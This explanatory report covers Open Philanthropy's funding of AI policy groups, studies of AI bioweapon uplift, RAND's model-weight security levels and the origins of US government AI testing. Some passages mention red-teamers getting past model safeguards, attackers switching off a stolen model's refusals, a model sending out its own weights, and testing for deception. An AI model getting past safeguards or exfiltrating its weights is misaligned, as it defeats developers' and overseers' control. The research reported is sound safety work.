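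CNAS's grants changed even more. In 2020 it received $116,744 for work by Paul Scharre, one of its AI specialists. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes the next grant, $101,187 for a working group with experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. The group was to look for ways to keep military AI from causing a war by miscalculation. The two later grants, worth about $1.7 million and $2.8 million a year, supported AI policy work in general.

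### How much of the money was Open Philanthropy's

Open Philanthropy's three 2023 awards to RAND together came to less than a tenth of RAND's 2022 income of over $350 million. Its share of RAND's grants, which are a small part of that income, was much larger. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* counts $50.0 million in grants from 2020 to 2024, of which Good Ventures gave $39.3 million. The next largest donor, Columbia University, gave $3.0 million. Government sponsors usually pay for studies they have asked for, while a gift at the president's discretion lets him choose the subject. Open Philanthropy therefore had far more effect on which new work RAND could start than on RAND's ability to keep operating.

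CSET depended almost completely on the foundation. Good Ventures paid Georgetown another $17.9 million for CSET in 2023, possibly as an installment of the 2021 grants. CNAS has a wider range of donors, including defense contractors and technology companies, which have at least as direct an interest in defense spending and AI policy as a foundation does.

Horizon's donors are harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that. Another $17.4 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which manage accounts for donors and pass on their gifts. Only the managers are named in the filings, so the public can't tell who supplied more than half of the grant money. Horizon's policy is to refuse money from donors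 who want the fellowship to produce particular policies, but outsiders can't check whether it follows that policy with donors they can't identify.

Other funders with similar concerns gave much less. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $1 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. Founders Pledge gave RAND $1 million in 2024.

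Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Open Philanthropy's known grants to RAND, CSET, CNAS and the fellowship from 2019 to 2025 total about $174 million, or about two and a half years of the five companies' lobbying at the 2022 rate. But the companies lobbied on many issues, including taxes and antitrust, while the foundation concentrated on a few subjects that few other donors were paying think tanks to study.

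### Would catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had attended the Senate's closed AI forum in September 2023, told Politico that the network's concerns were "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and write "fundamentally inappropriate" policies as a result.

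Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He said one concern might displace the other because Congress has so little patience for technology that people working on it feel they get "one shot". He compared the foundation's effort to the Washington network of Eric Schmidt, who had chaired NSCAI, and said both placed people around the capital and provided funding alongside them.

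RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks together with other effects of AI. CSET's spokeswoman, Tessa Baker, said some of its researchers emphasized real-world harm. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its worry about catastrophe. Zwetsloot said fellows' work included technology infrastructure in Africa and equity audits of AI tools.

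The record partly supports each side. Gary Peters added biological weapons to his concerns in March 2023 without dropping bias, but the reporting requirement in Biden's order left out tests for bias.

Civil rights advocates had less money and were less organized. In late September 2023 Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought the other side was "much more coordinated".

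### Would licensing help the largest companies?

On April 19, 2023, the day Matheny testified to the Armed Services subcommittee, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

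The email is unusually good evidence on timing, since it shows that Alstott's proposal had reached Congress five months before he testified to Hassan's panel. It also shows how incomplete the public record is, because a reader with only the September transcript would conclude that senators first heard of the idea at that hearing.

Raji objected that only a few companies could cope with licensing, so it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would apply only to companies with vast resources and would spare startups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems. A high threshold would cost a startup nothing at first, as Levine said, but if the startup grew, it would need a license just when it was ready to challenge the leaders, which would already have lawyers and testing teams.

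OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to require licenses, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them in June 2023 because they looked "like picking winners". Anthropic had closer ties to Open Philanthropy than OpenAI did, so those ties did not produce a common position. Raji's prediction remains untested because Congress never passed a licensing law.

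### Conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft bills from which its backers could gain. He thought Horizon broke that principle because of Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies, and described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress".

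Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon made these connections harder to see and called for full disclosure.

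Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not send fellows to particular offices and now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but he did not say how much of its current budget the foundation supplied. CNAS said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources for purposes that fit its mission. CSET claimed complete control over its projects and recommendations, and RAND said its rules kept funders from influencing its findings. RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board and called him "financially disinterested".

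These answers deal with profit, but a board member or trustee has duties to the company even without owning shares. Muehlhauser, for example, recommended RAND's October 2023 grant while he was on Anthropic's board. Matheny, who had joined Anthropic's trust the month before the grant, could spend the money as he chose. RAND's research could affect the rules Anthropic would have to follow.

The congressional offices mostly answered that elected officials made the decisions. Heinrich's office said senior staff always supervised his fellow. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Stretton's objection applies even if a fellow decides nothing, because an aide who drafts the first version of a bill already influences it.

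Lazzaro's summary in *Fortune* went further than Politico and described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence". Open Philanthropy had in fact published the first fellows' names, their hosts and the size of the grant, but the public could not see what the fellows wrote once they had arrived.

### Who kept access after January 2025

The CSET alumni who had helped write the chip controls were political appointees, so they lost their government jobs when the presidency changed hands. Some, including Chhabra, who went to Anthropic, joined organizations with a stake in the policy.

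Fellowships do not depend on the president in the same way, because each office chooses its own fellows. Horizon continued to place people in the executive branch under President Trump. Brian O'Neil, who finished a master's degree in biological threats at Georgetown in 2025, was to start at the Council on Strategic Risks and then move to an executive branch office, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*. Horizon's 2026 call for applicants includes the Commerce Department, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, among its examples of past hosts. Commerce contains both the export control bureau and the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, but the call does not specify which offices took fellows. Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology,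 which together took three of the first 15 fellows, are not among the examples.

In the summer of 2026 Horizon opened a second program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, to send experienced people to executive branch offices as soon as possible. According to a notice on Opportunity Desk, a listings site, the program is urgent because of the security implications of the latest models and a shortage of officials who understand AI and cybersecurity. In 2021 Open Philanthropy advertised for people interested in the long-term effects of technology on society. The new program instead recruits for "AI security-related issues", wording that suits a government with little interest in AI ethics.

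Open Philanthropy's philosophy, effective altruism, became a liability with the same government. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to push the military around, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider worry about AI before it could lead to regulation. Two months earlier, Horizon had listed the same department among its alumni's employers. Officials may accept a capable fellow while objecting to the movement behind the funding, but it is unclear how long that distinction will last if the attacks continue.

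Other organizations now run similar programs. In *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists introduced a group of fellows who will work on biosecurity, the AI safety workforce and testing frontier models for government use. Horizon has granted $544,000 to the federation and $240,000 to TechCongress, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

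### Did the money choose the message or the people?

Matheny, who already believed that AI could be dangerous, attracted funding to both CSET and RAND. Open Philanthropy backed CSET in 2019 largely because he would lead it. Tax filings from 2020 to 2024 show no grants from Good Ventures to RAND until 2023, the year after he became its president. Open Philanthropy explained the first gift to RAND by saying that his earlier work had impressed it.

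Ideas also went from think tanks to the funder, whose staff had drawn on Danzig's CNAS report to explain the first CSET grant. The foundation's influence on Scharre is less clear. He received its support in 2020 and later argued for licensing advanced AI, but by 2023 many people without its money were arguing for that too.

None of the critics in Politico's report cited a finding that a grantee had changed to please the foundation, and grantees contradicted one another in public. At Hassan's hearing, Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick of CSET had disagreed about how much AI would help terrorists and about what the government should do first. The foundation funded both organizations, which suggests that it did not dictate their conclusions.

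But choosing who works on an issue can change a debate without changing anyone's mind. Alstott and Murdick could study the danger full-time because their institutions had money for it. Fellowships gave congressional offices the same advantage, and an overworked staff director there was likely to turn to whoever knew about AI. Raji and Venkatasubramanian also had expertise, but they had to make their case from universities.

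## Research on bioweapons and stolen models, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Alstott told Hassan's Senate panel that existing AI could help terrorists cause pandemics. When Hassan asked about it, he said RAND was still working out how large the risk was, according to the transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

A chatbot that explains a biology textbook helps its reader in the same way a library does, so policymakers need to know how much more an attacker could do with a model than with the internet alone. Researchers call this difference uplift, and they can try to measure it by experiment, which they can't do with a general fear of AI. RAND tried to measure uplift in 2023, and others followed. RAND also studied the risk that a foreign government might steal an American company's best model, and categorized the possible thieves, methods of theft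 and defenses.

### RAND's mock attackers

RAND published the results of its experiment in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Teams of three researchers played attackers in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe or a private military company helping to prepare for another party's war. A typical team had a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Team members had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours each, to write an attack plan. They did no laboratory work.

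In each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and two others could also use a language model. RAND did not name the two models, which dated from summer 2023, and called them A and B. The researchers assigned scenarios and tools to the 12 teams at random.

Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, then judged the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met for two days, heard the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, and scored again. The researchers combined each plan's biological and operational scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3, compared with 5 from an ordinary average. This method suits the subject because an attack fails if either the biological or the operational part of the plan fails.

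Plans from teams with only the internet scored 3.52 on average, and plans from teams with a model scored 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time, so the difference was not statistically significant. No plan was rated satisfactory. Model A refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. Model B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers.

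Three extra teams tested whether a model could make up for missing knowledge. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last of all 15. The third team, whose members were skilled at getting around models' safeguards, wrote the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24. But only four specialists scored that plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded from the chat logs that the team owed its score to careful reading of published research, not to the model.

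A team's membership affected its results more than access to a model did, which is also the experiment's main weakness. With four teams in one group and eight in the other, differences between people could easily have hidden a modest benefit from AI. The experiment is fair evidence that the chatbots of summer 2023, with their safeguards on, did not turn poor plans into good ones. As the researchers acknowledged, it cannot show how close those models were to being useful. It also did not test laboratory work or later models.

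RAND had nevertheless published a finding that weakened what its own witness told senators. The finding also did not support the fears of Open Philanthropy, which had funded RAND's biosecurity work. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum explained in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* that publicizing the negative result seemed important after sharing earlier claims about the danger.

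But President Biden had signed his executive order, which covered the reporting of biological tests and rules for companies that make DNA, almost three months earlier. Officials had acted on expert judgment before RAND finished measuring the risk, and the researchers cited the order as a reason their work was needed.

### Better models and better tests

In August 2024, CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* compared the warnings of industry and government leaders with the evidence. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had told senators in July 2023 that there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. Vice President Kamala Harris had spoken of a danger to "the very existence of humanity". The CNAS analysts reviewed existing studies, without running an experiment of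 their own, and judged that AI's effect so far had been marginal.

They told policymakers to watch four things that could change that judgment: how well general models give laboratory instructions, how far automated laboratories reduce the need for skill, research on why some people are genetically more vulnerable to a disease, and progress in engineering viruses precisely. They also wanted regular testing of models and stronger screening by DNA suppliers. They would consider licenses only in the long term, for a narrow set of specialized biological design tools, if those became dangerous enough. Alstott, by contrast, had asked Congress in 2023 to let a government body hold back dangerous general models.

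CNAS also repeated Alstott's remark from the hearing that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" with non-state actors and biological weapons. Its report identified him in the main text by his former job on the National Security Council and named RAND only in the endnote. Within a year, a witness's comment about classified documents had become evidence in another think tank's report, although ordinary readers cannot check it.

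RAND returned to the question in June 2025 with a much more alarming answer. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenged recent claims that current models posed little danger. They listed "elements of success" in developing a biological weapon, such as getting materials and carrying out technical procedures, and argued that a language model can describe these in words. They tested three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Brent and McKelvey wanted better tests of this ability but thought it might already be too late for such tests to help much.

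The two RAND publications conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mouton's team compared people who had a model with people who did not, while Brent and McKelvey looked at whether the models' guidance was correct. Correct guidance is necessary for uplift but does not prove it, because the user might have found the same guidance elsewhere or been unable to follow it.

### Beginners in a laboratory

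The best evidence on whether people can follow a model's advice comes from outside the think tanks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. In one group, 76 people could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the best available models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

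The participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, received no instructions, and chose their own materials. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used an AI model.

Only four of the 77 participants with models completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Those with models did get further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models helped most in growing cells, where 69 percent of participants with them succeeded, against 55 percent without, and did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6 times, so they could not rule out that the models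 had no effect or even reduced the chance of success.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do a procedure teaches hand skills better than reading about it, and that beginners often cannot tell when a model is wrong. Trained scientists can spot these errors, which may be why AI has sped up their work in other studies. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how much a model could help a skilled attacker.

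Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed an important effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The researchers warned readers not to treat the result as an estimate of the worst case.

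The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, which authorized publication. AI companies would benefit from a reassuring answer, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial began. Ella Guest, who had worked on RAND's red-team study, and Shen Zhou Hong later wrote a paper with others about the difficulties of such trials. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites that paper.

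### What this says about models in late 2026

All the models in these three studies are now well out of date. The newest model in the laboratory trial came out in August 2025, and developers have since built much stronger ones that can work through long tasks on their own. The trial also shows that a good model is not enough if the user cannot carry out its advice, but newer models may explain the advice better, and automated equipment may leave users less to do by hand.

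RAND has moved on to testing agents. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (June 2026) gave seven agents access to specialized biological software. The agents could choose and begin using these tools, which could lower the expertise an attacker needs. The researchers tested only these first steps and recommended further tests of whether agents can design anything dangerous. RAND researchers are also trying to make testing cheaper. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used software to grade models' laboratory instructions, but said they needed a more rigorous study of its accuracy before drawing firm conclusions.

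AI developers now routinely test for biological risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, lists it as one of four systemic risks, along with chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The developer rated its model's effect as limited in all four. Its biological tests consist of knowledge questions and computer tasks, and the Cambridge trial suggests that high scores on such tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory.

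*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere and others, found existing studies of the risk "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and openness. It concluded that current models did not pose an immediate risk. Cohere sells models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but experiments so far have mostly supported it. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, also found no meaningful added risk beyond existing sources of information as of late 2024.

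Outsiders cannot settle the argument, because much of the evidence is secret. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that governments and companies keep key findings about attackers and biological tests confidential to prevent misuse, and that rules often forbid the most realistic tests. It also says recent progress has made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". This is a weaker claim than Alstott's in 2023, and the published research supports it better.

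### How someone might steal a model

A developer's safeguards against misuse work only as long as the developer controls the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Alstott and four colleagues, estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, but that someone who stole its weights could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. RAND presented the report to policy readers that May in a newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024).

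An interim version, with Jason Matheny as a co-author, had come out in 2023. Nevo told VentureBeat, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that models could plausibly have "significant national security importance" within two years. His example was the misuse of models to develop biological weapons. He saw that risk as connected to model theft, because even a model that refused dangerous requests would be a threat if someone stole it and could switch off its refusals.

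The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 people who worked at frontier AI companies. With their help, they sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill:

1. Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random.
2. Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or take whatever is easy.
3. Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
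4. Leading state-backed hackers and intelligence agencies in their ordinary operations.
5. The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most.

The researchers also identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Several groups cover ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, or breaking or bypassing access controls. One covers attacks specific to AI, such as rebuilding a model from its answers. The others cover eavesdropping on protected networks, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, and pressure on people through bribery, extortion or planted job applicants. RAND looked for a real case of each method and found one for the great majority. For a few methods, it relied on the word of several experts who knew of cases that were not public.

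The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against a technology company with ordinary security. For eight methods, they gave the three weaker classes the lowest rating but rated states higher. A company that had stopped every criminal could therefore still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service using one of those methods.

### Five levels of security

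RAND defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker. A company reaches a level by meeting all the requirements of that level and the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | An example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | More than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professional hackers | Weights stay on servers, never on employees' own machines |
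| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except when customers are using the model |

The SL4 limit works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than 11 days to remove a single terabyte, which gives guards time to notice. The limit also slows legitimate work. Some of the experts thought companies could adopt such limits at little cost, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use without stopping thieves.

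The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some believed SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others believed no defense would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also argued over how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. The lower levels are therefore much better supported than the upper ones, which are the levels that matter for competition with China. RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

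The levels also don't cover models whose weights developers publish, because anyone can download those weights without stealing them. RAND left it to others to decide whether publishing a model was too dangerous.

### How companies and officials have used the levels

RAND designed the levels to fill a gap in AI companies' own rules. By the end of 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies promising stronger protection for more dangerous models, but RAND thought such policies did not yet spell out the security measures. Biden's order required developers to describe how they protected their weights but gave officials no scale for judging the answers. With RAND's levels, an official or a board member could ask which kind of attacker a company could stop.

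RAND's security levels have caught on among specialists. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart assumed most of her audience had already read the report. She estimated most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that no company had said so publicly, so this is one specialist's guess. If she was right, most of the leading American companies could not yet reliably keep out an organized criminal group, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

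Officials contributed to the report from the beginning. RAND interviewed six of them and also thanked Anne Neuberger, then the deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, and Jason Clinton, who ran security at Anthropic. A CNAS researcher reviewed the draft. These contacts are good evidence that RAND's ideas reached the White House and the companies, but they don't show that the government adopted the levels. Two of the people RAND thanked for help with editing, reviewing and strategy, Matheny and Holden Karnofsky, had personal ties to Anthropic, which would be subject to any standard built on the report.

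In 2026 RAND extended the approach from weights to research secrets with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which examined the techniques that make AI models cheaper and better. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who stole them could skip years of work. These techniques are also much harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The paper listed 44 ways to obtain them, and the experts consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker.

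RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* found that the two lowest of its five security levels matched good industry practice and cost little. The two highest would require a company to work more like a weapons laboratory than a software firm, with safeguards such as isolated facilities, government-style background checks and limits on researchers' travel.

### Why security agencies could take up these subjects

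Bioterrorism and theft both involve human enemies, whom security agencies exist to counter. RAND's bioweapons teams wrote what the researchers called operation plans, a military term, and the categories RAND used for people who might steal AI models would be familiar to any counterintelligence officer. In a footnote, Mouton and colleagues compared their work to that of Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who insisted on studying nuclear war in detail. RAND already knew how to do this kind of research, and its government sponsors knew how to interpret it.

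The recommendations also fitted rules and institutions that already existed. RAND's SL3 includes a government standard for organizations that handle sensitive but unclassified information, SL4 adds the strictest security standard for unclassified government cloud services, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret material. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, test biological design tools with help from an existing interagency task force. CSIS warned, however, that the Trump administration's proposed budget cuts threatened the expertise needed for this work.

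At Hassan's hearing, Lankford had asked which values Congress should write into AI law. Alstott answered in his closing remarks that Americans disagreed about many values but largely agreed on national security and public safety, so a new agency could start there. He saw a security mission partly as a way to avoid the arguments over fairness and rights that had made other AI rules hard to pass.

Participants in a discussion that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January thought the uniform approach that governments have often taken to weapons of mass destruction was hard to apply to biology, because chatbots could help more people do harm while specialized design tools could let experts do worse harm. Treating theft as a contest with human spies also overlooks the risk that a model could send out its own weights. RAND's 38 methods include armed break-ins and military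 takeovers but not this, although a limit on how fast data can leave would slow down a model as well as a spy.

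## Government testing of AI models, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report their own test results but did not require the independent assessments Alstott wanted, and the government had few people who could tell a good test from a poor one. Two days after he signed it, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which would run its own tests. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It stayed in the same agency and kept many of the same duties, so the instructions each administration gave it show which risks that administration wanted the government to work on.

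### How the AI Safety Institute began

Commerce placed AISI inside NIST, the standards agency, which has specialized in measurement for more than 120 years. NIST does not license products, so AISI could advise companies but had no power over them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) listed three initial tasks for AISI: helping develop standards for safety, security and testing, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing places where researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". The last task could cover both engineered pathogens and biased hiring software. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also lists reducing algorithmic discrimination and supporting AI that preserves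 privacy.

The announcement coincided with Britain's AI Safety Summit, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended, and Britain was setting up an institute of the same name. Biden's order had not mentioned such an institute. The British example therefore explains the name and the timing better than any think tank paper.

The first leaders of the U.S. AI Safety Institute came from government and AI research rather than the think tanks. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Elizabeth Kelly, from the White House economic staff, as director, and Elham Tabassi, a longtime NIST official, as chief technology officer. In April 2024, Raimondo added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, as head of AI safety.

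Raimondo set out AISI's plans the following month in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. AISI would test advanced models, write guidance, coordinate research and join a network of similar institutes in allied countries. "Safety fosters innovation," she said, which was the argument Matheny had made to the House science committee a year earlier. AISI's scope was still wide. *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), from ANSI, which coordinates American standards, described it as covering national security, public safety and individual rights. By the order's first anniversary, a consortium of about 280 members was helping AISI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

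On August 29, 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with AISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* states that AISI would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, study how to measure and reduce their risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The announcement mentions no power to delay a release. Unlike the assessor Alstott wanted, AISI could only report its findings to the developer.

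The American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint tests in November and December 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. They tested how much the models could help with biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards and got past most of them with publicly known tricks. Neither test covered bias, so the American institute's testing was already narrower than its founding tasks while Biden was still president.

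### The senators' proposals of 2024

In April 2024, while AISI was hiring, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed giving some part of the government much stronger powers than AISI had. Their framework addressed what they called extreme AI risks, which they listed as biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware would have to report it and check their customers. Developers would have to notify the government before training a frontier model, protect the model from theft and get a license before releasing it.

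Romney had heard Alstott testify seven months earlier. The senators' plan followed Alstott's three stages of oversight (gathering chips, training and release) and suggested using the compute levels in Biden's order. Like Alstott, the senators listed several bodies that could run the new oversight, including the Commerce Department. Their plan matched RAND's more closely than the executive order did, because it included the power to withhold a release. But Romney was already talking about tests before release and a new agency when he arrived at that hearing, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023. RAND probably gave the plan its structure, but it is much less likely to have given Romney the idea of regulating.

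All four of the extreme risks involve people using AI to cause harm. Loss of control was not on the list, although Biden's order had mentioned it.

Two days later another group of senators, including Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, introduced a bill to write AISI into law. AGORA's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI legislation that CSET helped build, summarizes the bill as a measure to promote best practices, standards and an international coalition, with a report on rules that held AI back. In May Schumer's working group took a middle course, asking committees to develop standard risk tests. Congress passed neither the licensing plan nor Cantwell's bill. AISI therefore entered 2025 with no law establishing it, and a new commerce secretary could have closed it.

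### What the October 2024 memorandum asked agencies to test

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed the memorandum on AI and national security that his 2023 order had called for. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, opens with a commitment to use AI for security while protecting civil rights, privacy and safety. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* attributes the memorandum's focus on frontier models to the administration's belief that large, general-purpose systems had changed the whole field. Kelly told CSIS that AISI also concentrated on such models.

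In a memorandum, Biden made AISI the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. Lawfare lists the subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning a model's ability to act without a person directing it. AISI had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers were to find out whether a model could help hackers carry out attacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out harmful acts on its own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. Alignment researchers had worried about this last ability for years, and the memorandum made it a subject of government testing.

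The memorandum addressed deception less directly. It adopted the definitions in Biden's 2023 order, which listed evading human control through deception among the dangers of a dual-use foundation model. AISI had to write guidance on testing these models and managing their risks.

Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, would test AI models for nuclear risks. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of the models' hacking ability. AISI had no say over systems that the military and intelligence agencies used themselves, which came under separate rules.

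A few of the wider concerns survived. According to MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI*, AISI's guidance had to cover the use of AI to harass or impersonate people. AISI also had to develop or recommend ways of measuring models' general ability in science, mathematics, programming and reasoning, according to Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security and Trustworthiness*. These measurements help with risks nobody has listed yet, since a jump in general ability may be the first warning.

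Divyansh Kaushik, a national security consultant quoted by FedScoop, said the memorandum took "a very, very broad view of national security". The memorandum also framed AI in terms of competition. In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, the analyst Hanna Dohmen wrote that the authorities were partly trying to keep rivals such as China from exploiting AI against the United States.

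CSET alumni Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan were on the staff that produced the memorandum. It assigned AISI work that a Republican administration might also want done.

### New orders and a new name

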